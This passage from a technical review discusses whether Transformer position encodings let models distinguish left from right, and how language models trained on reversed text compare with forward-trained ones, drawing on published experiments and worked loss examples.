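On SQuAD, the learned table and the fixed sinusoids scored the same despite their different ratios. The three models with relative encodings also scored almost the same, although their ratios ranged from 1.19 to 1.67. The table did better than the sinusoids on GLUE, but Wang and colleagues attribute this to the special token at the start of the input. GLUE models make their predictions from that token, and a learned table can treat its position differently from all the others.

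Across twelve encodings, the correlation between the ratio and the score was 0.48 for GLUE and 0.32 for SQuAD 1.1. The highest correlation for any task was 0.63, on MNLI. A second measure, of asymmetry regardless of direction, averaged the difference between the attention from one position to another and the attention back. Its correlations were weaker, at 0.31 for GLUE and 0.15 for SQuAD 1.1.

Wang and colleagues infer that breaking symmetry helps slightly, especially when models attend more to preceding tokens. The evidence is thin. With twelve models, a correlation must reach about 0.58 to be significant at the 5% level, and only the MNLI result does. The models with high ratios also tend to have relative encodings, which differ from absolute ones in more than side preference. Correlations did rise above 0.5 when Wang and colleagues counted only the nearest few tokens, where a side preference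 should matter most.

### Putting the sign into the score

TENER, the name-finding model of Yan and colleagues, receives the sign of the offset directly. It has no position vectors in its input, and computes the score of a query at t and a key at s as

q_t · k_s + q_t · r_(t−s) + u · k_s + v · r_(t−s)

where q_t and k_s are the query and key, and u and v are trained vectors. The vector r_(t−s) contains sin ω(t − s) and cos ω(t − s) for each frequency ω.

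If v has the entries (b, a) for one frequency, the last term is a cos ω(t − s) + b sin ω(t − s), which is the same as the score of a block aI + bJ. An encoder with sinusoidal position vectors has to learn this form, while in TENER any choice of v gives it.

The second term goes further by letting the preferred side depend on the word, so the same head can attend to the left from one word and to the right from another. At frequency 1, for a query with entries (1, 0), the term is 0.841 for the previous token and −0.841 for the next. For a query with entries (−1, 0), the two values are swapped.

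The table gives F1 scores on all six datasets. The first four are in Chinese and come from social media, CVs, mixed sources and news, and the last two are in English. The middle version of the model divides attention scores by √d_k, as is usual, and the last version does not.

| Dataset | Training sentences | Plain Transformer | New encoding | New encoding, unscaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weibo | 1,400 | 46.38 | 57.40 | 58.17 |
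| Resume | 3,800 | 93.43 | 94.00 | 95.00 |
| OntoNotes 4.0 | 15,700 | 66.49 | 71.72 | 72.43 |
| MSRA | 46,400 | 88.35 | 91.67 | 92.74 |
| CoNLL-2003 | 14,000 | 89.57 | 91.06 | 91.33 |
| OntoNotes 5.0 | 59,900 | 86.73 | 87.94 | 88.43 |

The new encoding improved results on every dataset by 0.6 to 11 points. Leaving out the division added 0.3 to 1.1 points, and on the Resume dataset this helped more than the new encoding did. Yan and colleagues ran each experiment at least three times, with standard deviations all below 0.8, so the larger gains are not due to chance in a single run.

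These results don't isolate the effect of side, because no version of the model received distance without direction. Using |t − s| instead of t − s in the vector r would have provided this control, since each sine would then be the same at equal distances to the left and right. TENER also keeps position vectors out of the values, replaces the trained key matrix with a slice of the input, and drops the matrix that mixes the outputs of the heads.

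The plain Transformer had little chance to learn to tell left from right. Yan and colleagues trained it from scratch on these small datasets, except for pretrained word or character vectors, and gave it only one or two layers. The 11-point gain was on Weibo, the smallest dataset. In translation, too, ready-made position patterns helped most when data were scarce. The results fit the view that a sinusoidal encoder can learn to tell left from right but needs more text than these tasks provide. Resume doesn't fit as well, because it is the second-smallest dataset but gained the least from the encoding. However, the plain model already scored 93.43 there.

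TENER also uses a small encoder to read the letters of each English word, and there a plain sinusoidal Transformer did nearly as well as the new design. With the new design reading the words in both cases, the plain letter encoder scored 91.23 on CoNLL-2003 and 88.20 on OntoNotes 5.0, compared with 91.33 and 88.43 for the new one. A plain Transformer that couldn't tell left from right should do worse on letters, because their order matters, as in prefixes and suffixes. But words are short, and removing the letter encoder altogether lowered the score by only about three points, so there was limited room for a difference to appear.

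### Changing the sign and nothing else

In *Improve Transformer Models with Better Relative Position Embeddings*, Huang, Xu and colleagues (2020) ran the comparison that TENER lacks. They trained two versions of BERT without position vectors in the input. Each multiplies the query-key dot product by a trained number that depends on position. In one version, the number depends on |t − s|, so it is the same for tokens equally far to the left and right. In the other, it depends on t − s. The second version has about 74,000 more trained numbers in a model of 108 million, too few to matter by themselves.

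| Position information | SQuAD 1.1, exact match | SQuAD 1.1, F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Distance only | 80.82 | 87.96 |
| Distance and side | 81.44 | 88.86 |
| BERT's ordinary position table | 81.58 | 88.59 |
| Signed offset, with vectors instead of single numbers | 83.71 | 90.50 |

Adding the sign raised F1 by 0.9. When Wang and colleagues repeated fine-tuning on this test five times, the standard deviation was about 0.1 for most encodings, so chance variation in fine-tuning probably doesn't explain the gain. Variation between whole training runs could be larger, and Huang and colleagues report one result per version. Replacing each signed number with a vector added another 1.6 points, so the form of the encoding mattered more than the sign.

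The distance-only version did remarkably well for a model that meets all three conditions for being unable to detect reversal. BERT without any position information scored an F1 of only 36 in tests by Wang and colleagues. Distance therefore seems to provide most of the position information this task requires, although the two studies trained their models differently.

The distance-only model can also get information about direction, because BERT's input starts with a special token that stays in front when the words are reversed. The proof that each token gets the same output applies only when the whole input is reversed, including this token. In "dog bites man", "dog" is one place from the special token, and in "man bites dog" it is three places away. A head that attends to the special token can write this distance into a word's vector, and later layers can compare these distances to determine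 which word comes first. The gain of 0.9 therefore measures the benefit of having the sign directly in the attention score, and the benefit of having any information about the side could be considerably larger.

Other encoders differ in whether they distinguish left from right. *LittleBird* (2022), a model for answering questions about long texts, has a penalty that grows with distance, as in ALiBi, but learns separate rates for the left and the right. *Canary-1B-v2 & Parakeet-TDT-0.6B-v3* (2025) adapts ALiBi to a bidirectional speech encoder by making the penalty equal on both sides. Neither design isolates the effect of distinguishing left from right.

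*Attention's Gravitational Field* mainly compares separate coefficients for the two sides with ordinary sinusoids. In a three-layer English-to-German model, the coefficients gave a validation accuracy of 70.45%, against 70.59% for the sinusoids. If sinusoids left the encoder unable to use information about which side a token is on, the model given that information explicitly should have done better here. The coefficients scored higher than the sinusoids, at 70.73%, only when they were applied to the values too.

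No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated the comparison by Huang and colleagues in a text encoder with sinusoids. The closest recent experiment is in *Left-Right Symmetry Breaking in CLIP-style Vision-Language Models Trained on Synthetic Spatial-Relation Data* (2026), which examines a small model that matches images to captions and has to tell which of two objects is on the left. The paper splits the image encoder's attention scores into separate terms and removes them one at a time.

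Removing the mixed term between the query's content and the key's position reduced the model's ability to tell left from right the most. This term rises steadily across the picture, so the object on the right receives more attention whichever object it is. The encoder can therefore favour one end of the picture and infer the order from which object dominates the output, without computing whether one object is to the left or right of another. A text encoder could do the same with a term that rises along the sentence, and the dot product of two position vectors would not reveal this.

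## Whether models learn which way a text runs

An attention head can favour a token's left neighbour over its right one without detecting whether the whole text runs forwards or backwards. The position vectors are the same either way, so a model can detect a reversal only from the words. Several groups have trained language models on reversed text, and the models learned it almost as well as ordinary text. One researcher has argued on theoretical grounds that next-word training is "direction-blind", but neither his proof nor these experiments support that claim.

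### Both directions have the same minimum loss

A GPT-type model gives each token a probability based on the tokens before it. Its loss on a token is minus the natural logarithm of that probability, in units called nats, and its loss on a text is the sum over the tokens. The chain rule of probability splits the probability of a sequence into predictions that can start from either end:

P(a, b, c) = P(a) · P(b | a) · P(c | a, b) = P(c) · P(b | c) · P(a | b, c)

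where P(b | a) is the probability of b given a.

Suppose a language has three sentences. "Dog bites man" occurs half of the time, and "man bites dog" and "dog chases cat" a quarter of the time each. A perfect model predicts "dog bites man" with these probabilities:

| Direction | First prediction | Second prediction | Third prediction | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forwards | "dog": 3/4 | "bites": 2/3 | "man": 1 | 1/2 |
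| Backwards | "man": 1/2 | "bites": 1 | "dog": 1 | 1/2 |

The losses are 0.29 + 0.41 + 0 forwards and 0.69 + 0 + 0 backwards, so both totals are 0.69. The backward model's loss is 0 after its first word because only one sentence ends in "man".

In *Probability Consistency in Large Language Models*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2025) prove the same equality for any fixed order of the tokens. The equality holds only if the model predicts every token, including the first, so each sequence needs a special start token. Without one, the forward loss in the example would be 0.41 and the backward loss 0, so the reversed sentence would look easier to predict. They found this fault in three earlier comparisons.

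A model's average loss is the entropy of the text, which no model can reduce, plus a penalty for the difference between the model's probabilities and the true ones. *Arrows of Time for Large Language Models* (Papadopoulos, Wenger and Hongler, 2024) uses this to interpret experiments. The entropy is the same in both directions, so if two models that differ only in the direction in which they predict the text end up with different losses, the one with the higher loss has learned its direction less well.

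### The gap in eleven languages

The question is older than neural language models. In 1951 Claude Shannon compared guessing the next letter of a text with guessing the previous one. He noted that the two tasks had equal entropy in theory, and that guessing backwards felt much harder but gave only slightly worse scores.

Papadopoulos and colleagues trained pairs of models from scratch with the same settings and the same batches of web text, except that one model of each pair received the tokens of every passage in reverse. Most were GPT models with learned position encodings and a context of 256 tokens. The table lists the forward loss and how much higher the backward loss was.

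| Parameters | English, forward loss | English, backward | French, forward loss | French, backward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.9 million | 4.599 | −0.33% | 4.525 | +0.15% |
| 13.7 million | 4.064 | +0.10% | 3.964 | +0.63% |
| 22.0 million | 3.799 | +0.11% | 3.683 | +1.49% |
| 55.6 million | 3.416 | +0.26% | 3.293 | +1.64% |
| 162 million | 3.081 | +0.49% | 2.979 | +2.07% |
| 405 million | 2.880 | +0.76% | 2.788 | +2.65% |

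For the largest models in the table, perplexity was about 2% higher backwards than forwards in English and nearly 8% higher in French. The gap grew with model size. It also grew as the context increased from 16 to 512 tokens, so it seems to depend on connections between distant parts of a text.

All nine other languages they tested showed a gap in the same direction. For models with 405 million parameters, the gap ranged from 0.94% in Turkish to 2.4% in Greek. It was larger for models with 1.6 billion parameters in the four of these languages for which they list both sizes separately.

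The tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, could have favoured the forward direction because it was built from forward text. To check this, Papadopoulos and colleagues reversed the Greek and French texts letter by letter, built new tokenizers from the reversed texts and trained the models again. The natural reading direction kept the same advantage. Luo, Xu and colleagues object that a new tokenizer makes the two directions incomparable, but this objection applies only to the check, because the main results use one tokenizer per language.

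### Why backwards might be harder

Some calculations are easy in one direction and hard in the other. Papadopoulos and colleagues built a dataset of strings that contain two primes below 100,000, the smaller one first, followed by their product. The primes and the product determine each other, so the minimum loss is 17.6 nats in either direction. The forward model reached 22.2 nats, and all of its excess loss came from imperfect multiplication. The backward model, which sees the product first and has to factor it, reached about 30 nats. Its loss on the larger prime was 8.41 nats, even though the product determines that prime.

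They also propose a mechanism that could apply to language rather than arithmetic. In a second artificial dataset, the later half of each string is a function of the earlier half. GPT models learn the function more easily when each output bit depends on only a few input bits. In the inverse of such a function, output bits usually depend on more input bits. People learn language forwards, so the innovations that spread would be the ones that are simple in that direction, and these would tend to be less simple backwards.

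The evidence for this mechanism is limited. In one experiment, models that had learned an artificial language were trained on a slightly altered version of it. With six altered bits, the backward model adapted more slowly, with a loss of 0.387 after 400 steps, compared with 0.367 for the forward model. With two altered bits, the difference (0.353 against 0.347) was smaller than the variation between runs. The mechanism can produce a gap between the two directions, but nobody has measured whether it produces the gap in English or French, or explained why the French gap is more than three times as large.

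In *LEDOM*, Yin, Cheng and colleagues (2025) trained backward models with 2 and 7 billion parameters on 435 billion tokens. These models learned more slowly than matching forward models and ended with a higher loss. Yin and colleagues offer a different explanation, that the left context is on average more informative about a token than the right context. The chain rule rules this out, because the uncertainty that remains about each token, added up over a text, equals the total entropy whether the left or the right context is given. A finite model may be better at using the left context, but that only restates the gap.

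### Reversed neuroscience papers

A model with a higher loss is not necessarily worse at a task. In *Beyond Human-Like Processing*, Luo, Ramscar and Love (2024) trained GPT-2 models from scratch on twenty years of neuroscience publications, about 1.3 billion tokens. At each of three sizes (124, 355 and 774 million parameters), they trained one model on ordinary text and one on text reversed letter by letter.

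They tested the models on BrainBench, which has 200 pairs of abstracts. One abstract in each pair is real, and in the other neuroscientists have changed the result, for instance from "decreases" to "increases". The abstract with the lower perplexity counts as the model's choice. The backward models had higher perplexity than the forward models at every size. They were slightly more accurate on BrainBench, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.24). The largest models in both directions did better than human experts.

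The perplexities in this study are not strictly comparable, because each direction had its own tokenizer and the sequences had no start token. Luo, Xu and colleagues, including all three researchers from the original study, corrected both faults and trained 27 new models. The forward models still had lower perplexity at every size. The average difference, measured in standard deviations of the per-text differences, grew from 0.19 in the smallest models to 0.67 in the largest. Direction again had no significant effect on BrainBench accuracy. In the original study, backward models had also agreed less than forward models with human experts about which items were hard, but this difference disappeared in the new models.

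The two results are compatible because BrainBench compares two abstracts read in the same direction. If a backward model predicts every abstract slightly less well, both perplexities rise and the choice can stay the same. The test is also too small to rule out a modest difference, since the standard error over 200 items is about 3 percentage points at an accuracy of 70%.

Nine of the new models received the tokens of every passage in the same scrambled order. By the chain rule, this order has the same minimum loss, but the models' perplexity was more than two standard deviations higher. Reversal preserves the distance between every pair of tokens, while scrambling moves neighbours far apart. With GPT-2's position table, a model could in principle learn which positions hold words that were originally adjacent, but five passes through the data were not enough. The forward and backward models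 had similar attention patterns that favoured the nearest and most distant tokens, but the scrambled-order models did not.

### The argument that training is direction-blind

Sahasrabudhe (2025), in *Reversal Invariance*, makes a stronger claim than equal minimum loss. He argues that training on a text and training on its reversal are the same problem under different labels, so that matched training runs should have indistinguishable learning curves. The proof has four steps:

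1. A tokenizer built from reversed text produces the same tokens in reverse order, apart from a renaming.
2. Renaming the tokens has no effect if the rows of the word-vector table and the output weights change places accordingly.
3. Relative and rotary encodings need no change. With a learned position table, one can reverse the order of the rows, so that each token keeps its old position vector.
4. The network then runs on the reversed tokens with a reversed causal mask. It makes the same predictions as before, so its loss is the same.

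The reversed mask in step 4 cancels the reversal of the text. When "dog bites man" becomes "man bites dog", a model with a reversed mask still predicts "man" from "dog" and "bites", as it did before the reversal. A real GPT trained on reversed text keeps its ordinary mask, so it has to predict "dog" from "man" and "bites", which is a different task. The proof therefore does not cover the experiments it is meant to explain. For those, the chain rule guarantees only that the minimum loss is the same in both directions, and the gaps in eleven languages show that the learning curves differ.

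Step 3 also needs correcting. Reversing the rows of a table with 1,024 positions works only for texts that fill all 1,024. In a text of three tokens, the first token moves to position 3, but its old vector moves to position 1,024. A matrix can flip sinusoidal vectors, but it too depends on the length of the text. Rotary encoding does need a change, because reversal changes the sign of every offset and therefore of the sine part of the score. Changing the sign of the second entry in every pair of the queries and keys restores the score. These corrections don't matter in an ordinary training run on reversed text, where the mask stays the same and the positions don't need to be flipped.

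Even if the two training problems were mirror images, a model trained on one might still be able to tell the two kinds of text apart. Suppose a language has two sentences, "dog bites man", which occurs three quarters of the time, and "man bites dog", which occurs one quarter of the time. A perfect forward model has an average loss of 0.56 nats per sentence. A perfect backward model, trained and tested on reversed text, has the same loss, so the two problems are equally hard. But on reversed text the forward model's loss is about twice as high, at 1.11 nats, because reversal turns each sentence into the other and the model assigns the more common one a probability of only one quarter. The backward model has the same higher loss on forward text.

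The theorem compares two different sets of weights, one on a text and the other on its reversal. A model would be blind to direction if the same weights gave both texts the same loss. Sahasrabudhe defines a "time-reversal divergence" that measures how much the statistics of a text differ from those of its reversal. It equals the extra loss per token that a perfect forward model has on reversed text. He takes it to be positive for human language, in which case a well-trained forward model detects the reversal.

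He is right that the loss formula itself has no preferred direction. A model acquires its direction from the text it trains on.

### Forward-trained models on reversed text

Yu, Xu and colleagues (2024) report the most direct measurement in *Reverse Modeling in Large Language Models*. They continued training Llama 2, Meta's open model with 7 billion parameters, on text with the token order reversed. The model had previously trained on forward text. Its loss started high and fell quickly early in the continued training, but stayed above the loss of a copy that continued on forward text. The pattern was the same in English, German, Korean and Arabic.

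If Llama 2 were blind to direction, its initial loss on reversed text would not be high. One could detect a reversed page by giving the model the page in both orders and choosing the order with the lower loss. The high loss doesn't show that the model represents direction itself, since badly garbled text would also have a high loss.

When Yu and colleagues trained the same architecture from scratch, the forward and reverse losses were almost identical. This agrees with the other studies better than it may seem to, because the English gap that Papadopoulos and colleagues measured is only 0.02 nats, which would be hard to see in a plot of training losses. Yu and colleagues found some texts easier to predict forwards and others backwards, with the differences centred near zero. But their step-by-step comparison leaves out the first and last tokens, and the three-sentence example shows how much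 this can change the difference between the forward and reverse losses.

They say the losses are equal because the model learned from both kinds of text at once, but elsewhere they describe training on the two directions separately. If one model learned both, it must have inferred each text's direction from the first few tokens, since nothing else in the input marks it.

Two studies of shuffled text also show that GPT-2 models distinguish the order they trained on from other orders. In *Studying word order through iterative shuffling* (2021), GPT-2 could infer the original order of shuffled context words and then predict the next word with little loss of accuracy. In *Mission: Impossible Language Models* (2024), Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues trained GPT-2 models on English sentences shuffled by fixed rules. Each model had lower perplexity on sentences shuffled by its own rule than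 on those shuffled by another.

### A synthetic test with random strings

The gap in natural language could come from the text, from the Transformer or from both. *Directional Optimization Asymmetry in Transformers* (Sahasrabudhe, 2025) tries to isolate the Transformer's part by replacing language with 40,000 pairs of random eight-character strings, A and B. The branching factor K is the number of different A strings that share each B. The forward task is to produce B from A, which has one right answer. The inverse task is to produce A from B, which has K equally likely answers, so even a perfect model has a loss of ln K. The paper subtracts this minimum from the measured loss and reports the excess.

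The table compares a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters, trained from scratch, with a simple feed-forward network that has no attention or mask.

| Excess loss | K = 1 | K = 5 | K = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, forward task | 3.60 | 0.91 | 0.67 |
| GPT-2, inverse task | 3.60 | 2.07 | 1.57 |
| GPT-2, gap | 0.00 | 1.16 | 0.90 |
| Simple network, forward task | 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.42 |
| Simple network, inverse task | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.53 |
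| Simple network, gap | 0.01 | 0.22 | 0.11 |

Sahasrabudhe concludes that GPT-2's larger gap comes from the causal Transformer or its training, because the data favour neither direction. But the test compares learning a function with learning its inverse, and neither task reverses a sequence. In both, the given string comes first and the model then produces the characters of the answer in their normal order. This is closer to the multiplication example than to reading a text backwards.

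The data also make the forward task easier. At K = 5 it has only 8,000 different answers to memorise, while the inverse task has 40,000. Adding ln K back to the inverse figures gives GPT-2's actual losses on that task, which barely change across the three values of K (3.60, 3.68 and 3.65). The forward loss falls from 3.60 to 0.67 over the same range. So the gap grows because the forward task gets easier as the number of different answers falls, and there is little sign that branching makes the inverse task harder.

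Sahasrabudhe treats the zero gap at K = 1 as proof that the data are neutral. But with K = 1, both tasks consist of matching random strings one to one, so they are statistically identical and any network would show no gap. GPT-2 had also learned little by then, with a loss of 3.60 compared with 0.48 for the simple network.

The comparison between the two networks has other problems. The simple network trained for 50 passes through the data at a learning rate of 0.001, and GPT-2 for 20 passes at 0.0001. The simple network reads single characters, while GPT-2 uses a tokenizer built for English. A Transformer without a mask, trained in the same way, would have been a better control.

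The size of the gap is uncertain. The simple network predicts the eight characters independently, so with five possible answers nearly every character is uncertain, and the loss on a whole string can't fall below about 12 nats. Its reported loss is 2.30 before the subtraction, so this must be an average per character. GPT-2 predicts each token from the ones before it, so its minimum loss is 1.61 nats for the whole string, and only a fraction of that per token. If its losses are also averages, as they are by default in the software he used, then subtracting the full 1.61 makes its inverse excess too small. The true gap would then be larger than 1.16, and the two networks' figures would not be comparable.

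Pretrained GPT-2 models did almost equally well on the forward and inverse tasks at K = 5 (1.41 and 1.47), and did better on the inverse task at K = 8 (1.17 and 0.99). They have the same architecture and mask as the model trained from scratch. If the causal Transformer itself made inverse tasks harder, the effect should have appeared here too.

### Whether the position encoding matters

The forward-backward gap doesn't depend on one kind of position encoding. It appears in the GPT and GPT-2 models, which have learned position tables, and in the models of Yin and colleagues, which use rotary encoding. Papadopoulos and colleagues also found it in recurrent networks, which read one token at a time and have no position vectors. In their largest LSTM network, which has 101 million parameters, the backward loss was 0.66% higher than the forward loss in French and 0.15% higher in English. These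 gaps are smaller than those of a GPT model with about half as many parameters, but the networks differ in too many other ways to attribute this to position encoding.

Kallini and colleagues ran the only study here that changed the encoding and kept the rest of the model the same. They reversed each sentence in a collection of about 100 million words of English, and GPT-2 models trained on the result had slightly higher perplexity than models trained on the normal order. They then repeated all their experiments with GPT-2 models that had no position vectors and got order only from the causal mask, and they report that the results supported their main findings. But their sequences had no start token, so the small difference between normal and reversed English is less secure than the larger differences for shuffled text.

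None of these studies used sinusoidal vectors, and none trained a bidirectional encoder, where the symmetry of those vectors could matter most. An encoder that receives only the distances between tokens would have the same loss on a text as on its complete reversal, including special tokens. Training a sinusoidal encoder to fill in missing words in forward text, then comparing its loss on forward and reversed text, would show whether it had learned to tell the two directions apart.
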